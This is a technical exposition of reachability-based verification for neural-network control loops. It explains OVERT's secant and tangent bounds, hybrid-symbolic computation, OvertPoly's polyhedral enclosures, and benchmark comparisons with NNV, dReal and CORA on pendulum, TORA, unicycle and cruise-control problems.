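xy = exp(log x + log y) and x/y = exp(log x − log y),

and the right-hand sides contain only one-variable functions and sums. State variables can be negative, so Sidrane and colleagues first shift and rescale each factor to an interval [ξ, 1 + ξ], where ξ is a small positive constant. If x = a + bs and y = c + dt, with s and t in that interval, then

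xy = ac + bcs + adt + bdst,

and only the product st requires logarithms. Each product thus turns into three curved functions, and each of these brings its own error. The car in their experiments moves by its speed times the cosine of its heading along one axis and its speed times the sine along the other, so each axis takes four curved functions.

OVERT then replaces each curved equation with two inequalities. For example, v₁ = x² becomes

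L(x) ≤ v₁ ≤ U(x),

where L and U are piecewise linear. Sidrane and colleagues call this a *relational* overapproximation. The original equation is a function, which gives one v₁ for each x. The inequalities define a relation, which pairs each x with an interval of values that includes the true one. The solver can choose any v₁ in the interval, but the interval depends on x, so the two variables stay linked.

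### Secants, tangents and breakpoints

The graph of a convex function lies below the secant between any two of its points and above all of its tangents. For a concave function, these positions are reversed. OVERT therefore splits the interval at the function's inflection points, where it changes between convex and concave. For sin v₄ above, the only inflection point in the interval is at π.

To bound a convex function f from above on an interval [a, b], OVERT chooses breakpoints a = x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ = b and joins neighbouring points of the graph by secants. Any breakpoints give a valid bound. OVERT looks for those that minimize the area between the secants and the graph. The area under one secant is

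½ (f(xᵢ₋₁) + f(xᵢ)) (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁),

and each inner breakpoint xᵢ appears in two such terms. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁),

where f′ is the derivative of f. The graph at xᵢ must therefore be parallel to the secant between the two neighbouring breakpoints. This also makes sense geometrically. Adding xᵢ cuts a triangle off the region under that long secant, and the triangle is largest when its third corner is as far below the secant as possible.

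The single secant of x² on [0, 2] is the line 2x, and the gap 2x − x² is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1. For two secants, the condition is 2x₁ = (4 − 0)/(2 − 0), so they meet at x₁ = 1. The secants are x on [0, 1] and 3x − 2 on [1, 2], and the largest gap falls to 0.25, at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. With n secants, the breakpoints are equally spaced and the largest gap is 1/n². For functions whose curvature varies, the breakpoints are closer together where the graph bends most.

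The lower bound of a convex function consists of tangents, one for each interval between breakpoints. The area under a straight line over an interval equals the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint. No tangent lies above the graph at the midpoint, so the tangent that touches the graph there leaves the smallest area between the function and its bound. Choosing the breakpoints to minimize the total of these areas makes neighbouring tangents meet at each breakpoint, so the bound has no jumps.

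At an inflection point, a bound made of secants turns into one made of tangents. The secants end on the graph, but a tangent taken at the midpoint of a piece does not, so the bound would jump. OVERT prevents this by making the first and last tangents touch the graph at the ends of the interval. For x² on [0, 2], matching the accuracy of midpoint tangents this way takes one extra piece. Tangents at 0.5 and 1.5 leave a largest gap of 0.25. Tangents at 0 and 2 leave a gap of 1 at x = 1, and adding a third tangent there reduces the largest gap to 0.25.

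Piecewise-linear bounds preserve some of the relation between x and v₁, the variable that stands for x², so they can give a tighter range than treating the two separately. Suppose the update rule contains x² − x, with x in [0, 2]. The separate ranges of x² and x imply only that the difference lies in [−2, 4]. With two secants above x² and three tangents below it, the range of v₁ − x is [−0.5, 2]. The true range is [−0.25, 2].

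Sidrane and colleagues describe their bounds as optimally tight, meaning that each bound minimizes the area of the gap for a single one-variable function and a fixed number of pieces. The claim does not cover the whole update rule. They observed in practice that their conditions give a minimum, but did not prove that they always do. The bounds are sound either way, because every secant and tangent stays on the correct side of the graph even if the numerical routine places the breakpoints badly. If two tangents of a lower bound do not meet, OVERT joins them at the lower of their two values.

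To pass a bound to the solver, OVERT writes it as a sum of tent-shaped functions. Each tent is 1 at one breakpoint and falls linearly to 0 at the neighbouring ones, and OVERT multiplies it by the height of the bound at that breakpoint. The two secants above x² become

U(x) = max(0, min(x, 2 − x)) + 4 max(0, x − 1).

Each max and min that can go either way needs a binary variable, like an unstable ReLU.

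### One program for the plant and the controller

For the pendulum, Sidrane and colleagues use g = 1, ℓ = 0.5, m = 0.5 and a time step of 0.1. Let θ′ and ω′ stand for the next angle and angular velocity. The upper end of the range of ω′ is the solution of

maximize ω′ subject to

- θ′ = θ + 0.1ω
- ω′ = ω + 0.2v + 0.8u
- L(θ) ≤ v ≤ U(θ)
- u = c(θ, ω), with the same exact encoding of the ReLUs as in Sherlock
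- θ and ω in the current box

Three similar programs give the lower end and the range of θ′.

The variable v stands for sin θ, and the two inequalities that bound it are the only relaxation. In all their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough pieces to keep the relative error of each bound below 2 percent. Since |sin θ| is at most 1, v is off by at most 0.02 and ω′ by at most 0.004 in one step. More pieces mean more binary variables, but in these experiments solver time was much more sensitive to the controller's binary variables (see the section on solver time).

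OVERT can also bound smooth activation functions such as tanh, the same way it bounds the plant's functions. Sidrane and colleagues tried this on a pendulum controller with a single layer of 25 tanh neurons and found that the computed sets fit closely around the simulated states. However, they don't expect the approach to scale as well as it does for ReLU networks.

### Concrete, symbolic and hybrid-symbolic computation

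Like Sherlock with its learned plants, OVERT can take concrete or symbolic steps. Concrete steps restart from a new box each time, while symbolic steps put several copies of the loop in one program. Each additional symbolic step adds about the same number of constraints, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

With a nonlinear plant, symbolic steps still depend on intermediate boxes. The functions L and U are valid only over a given interval, so OVERT needs a range for θ at every intermediate step before it can bound sin θ there. To compute ten symbolic steps, it proceeds as follows:

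1. Bound the plant's curved functions over the current box and take a concrete step.
2. Repeat this from each new box until there are bounds for all ten steps.
3. Put ten copies of the plant and controller into one program, each with its own bounds, and require only that the first state lie in the original box.
4. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable after ten steps, and restart from the resulting box.

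The nine intermediate boxes may be loose, but they only set the intervals over which L and U must hold. A looser box makes L and U somewhat less accurate or requires more pieces. The final box is sound because every true trajectory stays inside the intermediate boxes and so satisfies all the bounds.

Sidrane and colleagues call this mixture *hybrid-symbolic*. For the pendulum, they computed symbolic sets at steps 10, 20 and 25. With a controller of two layers of 50 neurons, using only concrete steps took less than 4 minutes, but the sets were too loose to prove that the angle stays above −0.2167 radians. The hybrid computation proved this bound in just under 12 minutes.

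The gain was smaller for an adaptive cruise control system, where the hybrid sets were only modestly tighter. *TTT* gives figures for the car with a 100-neuron controller over ten steps. With concrete steps, the total volume of the computed sets was 37.7 times that of the boxes around a million simulated trajectories. With the hybrid schedule chosen by Sidrane and colleagues, the ratio fell to 4.9, but the computation took 400 seconds instead of 10. Volume magnifies the difference because the sets have four dimensions; measured by width, the ratios are 1.88 and 1.31.

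Sidrane and colleagues chose their schedules by hand. The algorithm in *TTT* chooses one automatically to fit a time budget. It starts with one step, then computes two steps symbolically from the initial set, then three, and so on, as long as it estimates the whole computation will stay within the budget. It then covers the rest of the horizon in symbolic jumps about as long as the longest it has reached. This makes the early sets very tight, so later sets inherit less error from them. For the car, the algorithm took 117 seconds and gave a volume ratio of 3.9, both better than the hand-tuned schedule's.

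### Asking only whether an unsafe state is reachable

OVERT can prove safety without computing a tight box around the reachable set. It can add the unsafe condition to the program, for example θₙ ≤ −0.2167 for the angle after n steps, and check whether any solution exists. Sidrane and colleagues call this check a *feasibility query*. If no solution exists for n = 1, 2, …, 25, the pendulum is safe for 25 steps. Concrete steps still supply the intervals for L and U.

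One such query replaces the two optimization problems per state variable that a reachable set requires, and the solver doesn't have to find an optimum. The time fell most sharply for a TORA controller with three layers of 100 neurons, from more than 18 hours to less than 9 minutes. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that the wide layers make the optimization problems especially hard, but did not establish the cause.

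A feasibility query also avoids the error introduced by the final box. In the cruise control benchmark, the distance between the two cars must stay above 10 + 1.4v, where v is the speed of the rear car. A box around the reachable states can combine the rearmost position of the front car with the foremost position and highest speed of the rear car, even if these never occur together. The feasibility query keeps the three variables linked. But every new property needs new queries, whereas a list of boxes can be reused to check many properties with little extra work.

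If the query does have a solution, OVERT returns a trajectory of the relaxed loop that reaches an unsafe state. This counterexample may be *spurious*, meaning that the real loop never behaves this way. Simulating the original update rule from the same starting state can show whether it is genuine. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant of the pendulum used in a competition for verification tools. OVERT took 70 seconds to find a trajectory that violates the requirement at step 10, and a simulation confirmed the violation. OVERT also proved that the requirement holds from step 11 to step 40.

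### Two guards against rounding errors

Both the piecewise-linear bounds and the solver's answers come from floating-point computations, and Sidrane and colleagues protect each of them separately.

Rounding can place the end of a secant slightly below the graph it should bound from above, and the program would then exclude some true values. OVERT therefore moves every point of U up and every point of L down by a small ε. A worked example for the sine function uses ε = 0.01. With the pendulum's parameters, this widens the range of ω′ by only 0.002 on each side per step.

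As a second guard, OVERT sets the edge of a box using the MILP solver's *dual bound* instead of the best solution found. When maximizing, the solver tracks both the best value it has found, which may be below the true maximum, and the dual bound, an upper limit on every solution that it computes from relaxations. It stops when the two are close enough. If it stops with a best solution of 0.498 and a dual bound of 0.503, a box that ends at 0.498 might leave out reachable states, so OVERT uses 0.503. Sidrane and colleagues report that the difference is small in practice.

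The dual bound also makes it safe to stop the solver early, which *TTT* does to keep to its time budget. Once a query has used up its time, the solver may stop as soon as the relative gap between the primal and dual bounds is below 50 percent. The resulting box is looser but still sound.

Some numerical risk remains despite these guards, because the solver computes the dual bound in floating-point arithmetic. A feasibility query also has nothing to maximize, so the dual bound cannot guard against a wrong answer of "no solution". Johnson and colleagues describe OVERT as "sound, modulo finite precision arithmetic". Solvers that use exact rational numbers would avoid these rounding errors, but they are usually much slower.

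### Pendulum, TORA, car and cruise control

Sidrane and colleagues tested nine loops on a 28-core machine: two pendulum controllers, three for TORA, three for the car and one for cruise control. Their software, *OVERTVerify.jl*, is public. It uses the free solver GLPK by default, but the experiments used the commercial solver Gurobi, which tends to perform better.

OVERT proved that the pendulum stays above its limit for 25 steps with either controller. Computing the reachable sets took 99 seconds with the smaller controller, which has two layers of 25 neurons.

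For TORA, x₁ had to stay within [−2, 2] for 15 steps of 0.1 time units. OVERT proved this for all three controllers. Computing the reachable sets took just under 4 minutes for three layers of 25 neurons and a little over 18 hours for three layers of 100. These times are useful for comparing tools, but we learn little about the controllers from the proofs, because the requirement holds for any controller. Let r be the distance of (x₁, x₂) from the origin. One step of the update rule multiplies r by at most 1.005 and adds at most 0.01, whatever the control input. Since r starts at 0.99 or less, it cannot exceed 1.23 within 15 steps.

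The car had to reach a small rectangle around the origin within ten steps. None of the sets OVERT computed overlapped the rectangle, which proves that the car never gets there in time from any of its starting states. This is unsurprising, because the car starts almost 10 units away at a speed of 1.5 and would need an average speed of nearly 5 to cover that distance in ten steps, which last only 2 time units. The original benchmark allows 10 time units. Using OVERTVerify with 50 steps, Akinwande and colleagues proved in *Polyhedral Enclosures* that the car reaches its goal.

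In the cruise control problem, which has six state variables, the car in front brakes and the car behind must keep a safe distance for 55 steps. OVERT proved this in less than 15 minutes, only 1.24 times as long as it needed for the larger pendulum controller, although the pendulum has just two state variables. The number of state variables determines how many programs OVERT has to solve but not how hard each one is, so it does not by itself determine the time.

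Products of variables can make the programs much harder to solve. Akinwande and colleagues ran OVERTVerify on a simplified aircraft model that also has six state variables, but its equations multiply several of them together. With symbolic steps, the computation exceeded three hours by the third step. Each product adds three curved functions to every copy of the plant, though the controller also differs, so the products may not explain all of the increase in running time.

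### NNV and dReal

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV and dReal on the smallest pendulum and TORA controllers, with a time limit of 12 hours. NNV computes reachable sets for closed loops with neural network controllers. dReal is a general solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, so they compared it with OVERT's feasibility queries.

| Method | Pendulum, 25 steps | TORA, 15 steps |
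|---|---|---|
| OVERT, reachable sets | 99 s, proved | 232 s, proved |
| NNV, reachable sets | 483 s, no proof | timeout |
| OVERT, feasibility queries | 77 s, proved | 79 s, proved |
| dReal | timeout | 12,655 s, proved |

On the pendulum, NNV's sets for the first 20 steps were up to 1,000 to 10,000 times as wide as OVERT's. From step 21 on, they no longer contained the true reachable set, and they eventually shrank to lines. Sidrane and colleagues attribute this to numerical errors, since the sets had grown to a width of about a million. On TORA, NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes by the eighth step because unstable ReLUs kept splitting its sets.

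The comparison with NNV is not entirely fair. NNV supported only continuous-time plants at the time, so Sidrane and colleagues added discrete-time support themselves. They also did not split the initial set for either tool, although splitting can tighten the sets that both compute. dReal can handle the sine directly but has no special method for the many ReLUs, so its result mainly supports the narrower conclusion that a general nonlinear solver is a poor choice for a loop with a neural controller.

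Akinwande and colleagues later compared OVERTVerify with a discrete-time version of CORA. One TORA problem had a stricter requirement, that all four variables stay within [−2, 2] for 20 steps. OVERTVerify proved this, but CORA did not, and CORA's final set had about 900 times the volume of OVERTVerify's. CORA did prove the TORA property in the CLIPPER tests, so its failure here may come from its settings rather than from a basic limit of its method.

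### From the update rule to the differential equation

OVERT's proofs apply to the update rule, not the differential equation, so Sidrane and colleagues reject comparisons with continuous-time tools such as Sherlock and Verisig.

Their update rules come from Euler's method,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + Δτ f(xₜ, uₜ),

which follows the current direction of motion in a straight line for a whole time step. Without its small sine term, TORA's cart satisfies dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁, so the point (x₁, x₂) moves around a circle. An Euler step follows the tangent to this circle and ends outside it, which multiplies the radius by √(1 + Δτ²).

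With Δτ = 1, the radius grows by 41 percent per step, or about a thousandfold in 20 steps. Johnson and colleagues simulated TORA with its neural controller. The states of the system discretized with this step size reach the hundreds, while those of the continuous system stay below about 1.5. With Δτ = 0.1, as in OVERT's experiments, the radius grows by only 0.5 percent per step, but over the 20 time units of the original benchmark it would still grow by a factor of 2.7.

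For the pendulum, Euler's method errs in the more dangerous direction because it makes the pendulum fall more slowly than the real one. Near the upright position and without a motor, the deviation from upright grows like e^(√2·t). Over 25 steps of 0.1 time units, it grows by a factor of about 34, but by only about 27 under Euler's method. A controller that catches the discretized pendulum in time might therefore fail on the differential equation.

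The time step also changes how often the controller acts. Dutta and colleagues designed the largest TORA controller to read the state once per time unit, but OVERT's update rule applies it ten times as often. OVERT's 15 steps cover 1.5 time units, while Sherlock's proof covers 20. Sherlock took 37 seconds with this controller and OVERT took more than 18 hours. Because the tools analyzed different loops over different periods, Sidrane and colleagues are right that these times do not show which tool is faster. However, only Sherlock's proof covers the differential equation, which matters to someone who needs a guarantee about the physical system.

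As with a learned plant, one could extend the proofs by adding the model's error, here the discretization error, as a disturbance. By Taylor's theorem, an Euler step is off by at most Δτ²/2 times the largest magnitude of the state's second derivative during the step. For TORA's x₁, the second derivative is −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, whose magnitude is at most 2.1 as long as |x₁| ≤ 2. With Δτ = 0.1, the error in x₁ is then at most 0.0105 per step. A MILP can represent this error with an extra variable between −0.0105 and 0.0105. The other state variables would need similar terms, and the sets would become looser with every step.

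Even then, the proof would cover only the ends of the time steps. For linear plants, a standard way to cover the times in between is to enlarge the initial set and the set of inputs so that the computed sets also contain the trajectories between steps. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) describes how to do this. According to *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026), a coarse enclosure of the first time step is enough if the step is short. For nonlinear plants, flowpipe tools such as Flow* cover the times between steps.

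## OvertPoly and polyhedral enclosures

OVERT rewrites products with logarithms, which adds three curved functions per multiplication. OvertPoly (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025, preprint) bounds products and quotients directly on a grid of points. It still uses OVERT's secants and tangents for functions of one variable, and it keeps the exact encoding of the ReLUs.

The conference paper, *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures*, appeared at Learning for Dynamics and Control in June 2026. A later, longer version of the preprint, *Polyhedral Enclosures*, adds experiments with retrained controllers and measures the effect of individual design choices.

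The running example in both is the car from OVERT's experiments, which the competition calls the unicycle. It moves along one axis at a rate of x₄ cos x₃, where x₃ is the heading and x₄ the speed. OVERT needs four curved functions for this term, whereas OvertPoly needs one enclosure in two variables.

### Bounding sets and enclosures

Take the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ cos x₁, with both variables between −5 and 5. Choose a finite set of points in this square, and give each point p a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p). The points and their values form a *bounding set*.

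To turn these values into bounds on f, we divide the square into triangles whose corners are the chosen points. Over each triangle, the three lower values define a flat floor and the three upper values define a flat ceiling. The region between the floors and the ceilings is the *polyhedral enclosure*. The bounding set *encloses* f if the graph of f over the square lies entirely inside this region.

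The simplest choice uses only the four corners of the square, with L = −5 and U = 5 at each. The enclosure is then a cube with sides of length 10. It contains the graph, because |x₂| ≤ 5 and |cos x₁| ≤ 1, but its bounds on f are the same for every x₁ and x₂. A tighter enclosure needs more points.

For n variables, the triangles become *simplices*, shapes with n + 1 corners, such as tetrahedra for n = 3. OvertPoly uses Delaunay triangulations, in which no chosen point lies strictly inside the sphere through any simplex's corners. On a rectangular grid, this rule keeps every simplex within one grid cell. It allows either diagonal to divide a rectangular cell, because all four corners lie on the same circle. The definition therefore requires the graph to stay inside the enclosure for every Delaunay triangulation.

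The choice of diagonal can matter a great deal. The product x₁x₂ on the unit square is 1 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the other three. Suppose L and U both take these values. If the diagonal runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the floor and the ceiling are both 0 at the centre of the square, where the product is 0.25. If it runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), they are both 0.5 there. So with either diagonal, exact values at the grid points fail to enclose the product.

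### Lifting, interpolation and addition

To build an enclosure of x₂ cos x₁, OvertPoly starts from bounds on cos x₁ and on x₂. A smaller region makes the steps easier to follow, so let x₁ lie between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The cosine is concave there. One secant below it and the tangents at both ends above it give these values:

| x₁ | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
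| U | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |

The two tangents meet at 0.45, so the bounding set needs a point at 0.45 even though the secant has no breakpoint there. Two points are enough for x₂, with L = U = 1 at x₂ = 1 and L = U = 2 at x₂ = 2.

*Lifting* turns the bounds for the cosine and for x₂ into bounding sets in two variables. OvertPoly copies the cosine's three points to x₂ = 1 and to x₂ = 2 without changing their values, and copies the two points for x₂ to x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1. Each function stays enclosed because neither it nor its bounds depend on the added variable.

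The cosine now has six points but x₂ has only four, so *interpolation* adds the two missing points, (0.45, 1) and (0.45, 2). Their values, read off the existing floor and ceiling, are 1 and 2. In general, a new value is a weighted average of the values at the corners of the old simplex that contains the new point.

On a grid, this too keeps the function enclosed. Every new cell lies within an old one, so the height of the new ceiling at any point is a weighted average of the old cell's upper values. The lowest such average at that point is the ceiling of one of the old Delaunay triangulations. By definition, f lies below all of those ceilings, so it also lies below the new one. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to the floor. The argument fails for scattered points, because adding a point can change the triangulation so that new triangles cut across old ones. OvertPoly therefore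 uses only grids.

When two functions f and g have bounding sets on the same grid, OvertPoly bounds f + g by adding their lower values at each point and adding their upper values. Over any simplex, the lower bound on f + g is the sum of the lower bounds on f and g, so f + g stays above it. The same reasoning applies to the upper bound. For f − g, OvertPoly gets the lower value by subtracting the upper value of g from the lower value of f, and the upper value by subtracting the lower value of g from the upper value of f.

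### Multiplication and division

Multiplying the values at the grid points would not be sound, as the unit square showed. OvertPoly works cell by cell instead:

1. In each cell, take the smallest lower value and the largest upper value of each factor. This gives every factor an interval that holds throughout the cell.
2. Multiply the endpoints of the two intervals in all four combinations, and keep the smallest and the largest product.
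3. Give each grid point the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound among all the cells it belongs to.

In the example, the cosine lies in [0.79, 1] in the left cell and in [0.54, 1] in the right cell, and x₂ lies in [1, 2] in both. The product therefore lies in [0.79, 2] on the left and [0.54, 2] on the right. The two points at x₁ = 0 receive the first interval, and the other four, including the two on the shared edge, receive the second.

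After step 3, every corner of a cell has an upper value at least as high as the cell's upper bound. The ceiling is an average of corner values, so it cannot fall below that bound, whichever diagonal divides the cell. The floor cannot rise above the lower bound for the same reason. Division works the same way, provided the enclosure of the divisor does not contain zero.

These bounds are loose on a coarse grid. At (0, 1), the true value is 1 and the interval is [0.79, 2]. Refining the grid tightens the bounds slowly. For x₁x₂ on the unit square, the true value at the centre is 0.25. Ten intervals along each axis give bounds of 0.16 and 0.36 there, and twenty give about 0.20 and 0.30, so halving the cell width halves the gap. OVERT's secants tighten faster, because halving their width divides the gap by about four.

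For functions of two variables, Akinwande and colleagues can tighten the product with *McCormick envelopes*, a standard relaxation in optimization. If x ≥ a and y ≥ c, then (x − a)(y − c) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ ay + cx − ac.

The upper limits of x and y lead to three similar inequalities, one more lower bound and two upper bounds. In a cell of width w and height h, the lower and upper bounds are at most wh/2 apart. This gap is 0.005 on the grid with ten intervals per axis, and halving both w and h divides it by four. If the factors are only known within bounds, as the cosine is here, their errors add to this gap.

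### The mixed-integer program

Suppose the grid has points p₁, …, p_d, and the triangulation has simplices S₁, …, S_m. OvertPoly gives each point a weight λⱼ and each simplex a variable bᵢ that must be 0 or 1. With y standing for f(x), the constraints are

- λ₁ + … + λ_d = 1, with every λⱼ ≥ 0
- b₁ + … + b_m ≤ 1
- λⱼ ≤ the sum of bᵢ over all simplices that have pⱼ as a corner
- x = λ₁p₁ + … + λ_d p_d
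- λ₁L(p₁) + … + λ_d L(p_d) ≤ y ≤ λ₁U(p₁) + … + λ_d U(p_d)

The weights add up to 1, so at least one is positive, and the third line allows that only if one of the bᵢ is 1. Then only the corners of the corresponding simplex can have positive weights. The fourth line places x inside the simplex, and the position of x determines the weights. The last line therefore keeps y between the floor and the ceiling at x.

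The encoding uses one binary variable per triangle, so the small example, with two cells and four triangles, has four. A grid with ten intervals along each of two axes has 200 triangles and needs 200 binary variables. With three axes, the grid has 1,000 cells, each of which splits into at least five tetrahedra, so the encoding needs at least 5,000 binary variables. Sidrane and colleagues restricted OVERT to functions of one variable to avoid this growth. OvertPoly handles functions of several variables despite the growth, which is reasonable as long as each equation of the plant couples only a few variables. The section on solver time covers a more compact encoding.

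The update rule has the form

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + δ(fᵢ(x) + uᵢ + εᵢ),

where δ is the time step and ε a bounded disturbance. To find the upper end of the next range of xᵢ, OvertPoly solves

maximize xᵢ + δ(yᵢ + uᵢ + εᵢ) subject to

- the constraints above for each fᵢ, with its own yᵢ
- u = c(x), with the exact encoding of the ReLUs
- x in the current box
- ε in the set of allowed disturbances

Minimizing the same expression gives the lower end. OvertPoly takes concrete and symbolic steps as OVERT does. It also keeps a graph of which equations depend on which variables, and uses that graph to leave irrelevant parts of the model out of each program.

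For the unicycle's first step, a very coarse enclosure is enough. The heading starts between 2.1 and 2.11 radians and the speed between 1.5 and 1.51, so a single cell bounds x₄ cos x₃ between about −0.775 and −0.757. With δ = 0.2, this uncertainty adds less than 0.004 to the width of the range of x₁, which is initially 0.05. As the boxes grow, the enclosure needs more cells to stay useful.

In the benchmarks the disturbance ε is zero, apart from ±0.0001 in the unicycle's speed equation.

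### Comparison with OVERTVerify and CORA

Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, the software for OVERT, and with a discrete-time version of CORA, on four competition problems with ReLU controllers. All tools ran on the same type of desktop processor. For the unicycle, both MILP tools took five rounds of ten symbolic steps, and OvertPoly used McCormick envelopes. Concrete steps were enough for the other three problems. The table lists the volume of the last reachable set, which was estimated by sampling for CORA.

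| Benchmark | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.1 s, volume 0.0527 | 0.7 s, volume 0.0524 | 0.7 s, volume 1.84 |
| Cruise control | 12 s, volume 0.0134 | 111 s, volume 0.0132 | 4.8 s, volume 684,000 |
| TORA | 562 s, volume 0.666 | 984 s, volume 0.643 | no proof, volume 603 |
| Unicycle | 3,941 s, volume 0.000016 | 16,348 s, volume 0.000010 | crash |

OvertPoly was about nine times as fast as OVERTVerify on cruise control, 1.8 times as fast on TORA and four times as fast on the unicycle, but slower on the pendulum. Its sets were larger on all four problems, by about 60 percent on the unicycle and at most 4 percent on the other three. Measured by width, the unicycle sets were only about 12 percent larger.

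The longer version describes the 1.8-fold speed-up on TORA as a gain over CORA. That must be a slip, because CORA proved nothing on TORA and the table gives no time for it. The figure is OVERTVerify's time divided by OvertPoly's, and the conference version correctly describes it as a speed-up over OVERTVerify.

In the abstract of the conference paper, Akinwande and colleagues report an order-of-magnitude improvement over the previous state of the art. In this table, only cruise control comes close. The gap between the two MILP tools is much larger in long symbolic computations, which the section on solver time covers.

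Of the benchmarks in the table, only the unicycle multiplies two different state variables. The pendulum and TORA each contain one sine, and the cruise control model contains only squares of single variables. The speed-up on cruise control must therefore come mainly from something other than the handling of products, and the ablations suggest that it comes from the dependency graph.

The unicycle is a fair test of the new bounds because its difficulty comes from the plant. In their later work on CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues found that only seven of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in a first pass with concrete steps. But OvertPoly and OVERTVerify also use different encodings, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of directly bounding products.

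An experiment with CLIPPER comes closer to doing so. CLIPPER starts from the same kind of grid but reduces each enclosure to a single pair of affine bounds. Akinwande and colleagues compared bounding each product in the unicycle model as a whole with splitting it into simpler operations and bounding those separately. They gave every variant 50 gradient steps to tune its slopes and did not split the state space. Bounding the whole product was again faster but less precise. At step 15, its set had 3.3 times the volume, but the computation took 12 seconds instead of 88.

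### How far CORA's failures count

CORA proved the cruise control property even though its final set was about 50 million times as large as OVERTVerify's. Akinwande and colleagues explain in the longer version that the property involves only some of the state variables, so very loose bounds on the accelerations do not directly hinder the proof.

Akinwande and colleagues tried every available combination of CORA's settings on TORA without success. They conclude that CORA's lack of precision limits it on harder problems. The CLIPPER tests contradict this conclusion, since CORA proved both the TORA and the unicycle property in them, each almost 300 times as fast as OvertPoly.

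For those tests, Akinwande and colleagues used a 2026 release of CORA and let it split the initial set recursively. They also took its options for each problem from CORA's competition scripts, but report that this changed only the volumes, not which properties CORA could prove. The splitting or the newer release is therefore the more likely explanation. OvertPoly might also benefit from splitting, but it would have to solve its programs again for every cell.

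The longer OvertPoly paper gives a time step of 0.1 for TORA and the CLIPPER paper gives 1, which complicates the comparison. With a step of 1, the growth caused by Euler's method would carry the cart out of the permitted region within five steps whatever the controller did, so no sound tool could prove the property. The CLIPPER tests presumably used 0.1 too.

The pendulum row shows only how long the tools take to compute the sets. Akinwande and colleagues list the pendulum's requirement among those that do not hold, so the tools could not have proved it.

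### Retrained controllers of different widths

The competition supplies one controller for each of these problems, and that controller's weights may favour one tool. In the longer version, Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained new controllers for TORA and the unicycle to imitate model predictive control. The new controllers have the same number of layers as the originals and half, the same or double the number of neurons per layer.

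| Controller | Neurons per layer | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | OvertPoly's volume relative to OVERTVerify's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 50 | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.04 |
| TORA | 100 | 2.0 s | 2.2 s | 1.04 |
| TORA | 200 | 3.0 s | 2.9 s | 1.04 |
| Unicycle | 250 | 1,308 s | 9,294 s | 1.29 |
| Unicycle | 500 | 1,165 s | 4,782 s | 1.38 |
| Unicycle | 1,000 | 2,952 s | 13,927 s | 2.34 |

On TORA, network size again predicts difficulty poorly. OvertPoly needed 562 seconds with the competition's controller and 2 seconds with a new controller of the same size. Akinwande and colleagues infer that the network accounted for most of the solving time in the original problem. This also explains why OvertPoly gained so little on that problem, since both tools encode the network in the same way.

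On the unicycle, OvertPoly was four to seven times as fast as OVERTVerify. Neither tool's time rose steadily with width, and both were fastest with 500 neurons. There was only one controller per size, so it's impossible to tell an effect of width from chance variation in training.

The unicycle rows measure speed and tightness, but they hardly prove that the car reaches its goal. The final sets have volumes between 23 and 54, too large to fit inside the goal region, which has a volume of only 0.035. The last step, at least, therefore doesn't show that the car reaches the goal. With the competition's controller, the final set was about a two-thousandth of the size of the goal region.

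### Which loops OvertPoly can handle

OvertPoly supports only four of the 12 problems in the CLIPPER tests. Seven of the other eight have controllers with sigmoid or tanh activation functions, which its ReLU encoding does not support. The remaining problem is an airplane with 12 state variables, six control inputs and a ReLU controller. Akinwande and colleagues report that the encoding of this problem is too large for either MILP tool.

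The plant dynamics must be built by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing one-variable elementary functions (trigonometric functions and their inverses, exponentials and logarithms). Akinwande and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the method could extend to arbitrary nonlinear functions, because a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold shows that any continuous function of several variables can be written using sums and compositions of one-variable functions. That seems optimistic, because the one-variable functions in the theorem need not be smooth, and OVERT's bounds require a second derivative.

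Plants that multiply many variables together remain difficult even when they meet these conditions. The number of simplices grows quickly with each additional variable, and each multiplication widens the bounds from the previous one. On the grid with ten intervals per axis, interval multiplication bounded x₁x₂ at the centre of the unit square between 0.16 and 0.36, a gap of 0.8 times the true value. Multiplying the result by a third variable x₃ gives bounds of 0.036 and 0.294 at the centre of the unit cube, a gap of about twice the true value of 0.125. McCormick envelopes tighten products of two variables, but Akinwande and colleagues offer no counterpart for products of three or more.

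An enclosure relates the current state to the next one and can be used when either is known. Akinwande and colleagues use this in FABRIC to compute which earlier states lead to a given set of later states.

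## Computing backward from unsafe states

All the methods so far start from the initial states and compute where the loop can go. Backward analysis starts from a target set, such as the unsafe states, and computes which states the controller can drive into it. For one step, these states form the target's *backward reachable set*,

{x : f(x, c(x)) lies in the target}.

Taking this set as the next target gives the states that reach the unsafe set in two steps, and so on. If the initial set contains no unsafe state and does not overlap any of the first T backward sets, the loop is safe for T steps. In the scalar loop, x' = 0.5x, so the states in [1.2, 1.6] enter [0.6, 0.8] in one step. The initial set [−1, 1] contains none of them.

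Working backward helps most when trajectories separate. A robot may pass an obstacle on either side, depending on where it starts. A single convex set that contains both groups of trajectories also contains the obstacle between them, so a forward method raises a false alarm. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) therefore starts from the obstacle. This computation can also finish early if the controller never steers the robot into the obstacle from outside, because the first backward set may show this. A forward method has to work through the whole horizon.

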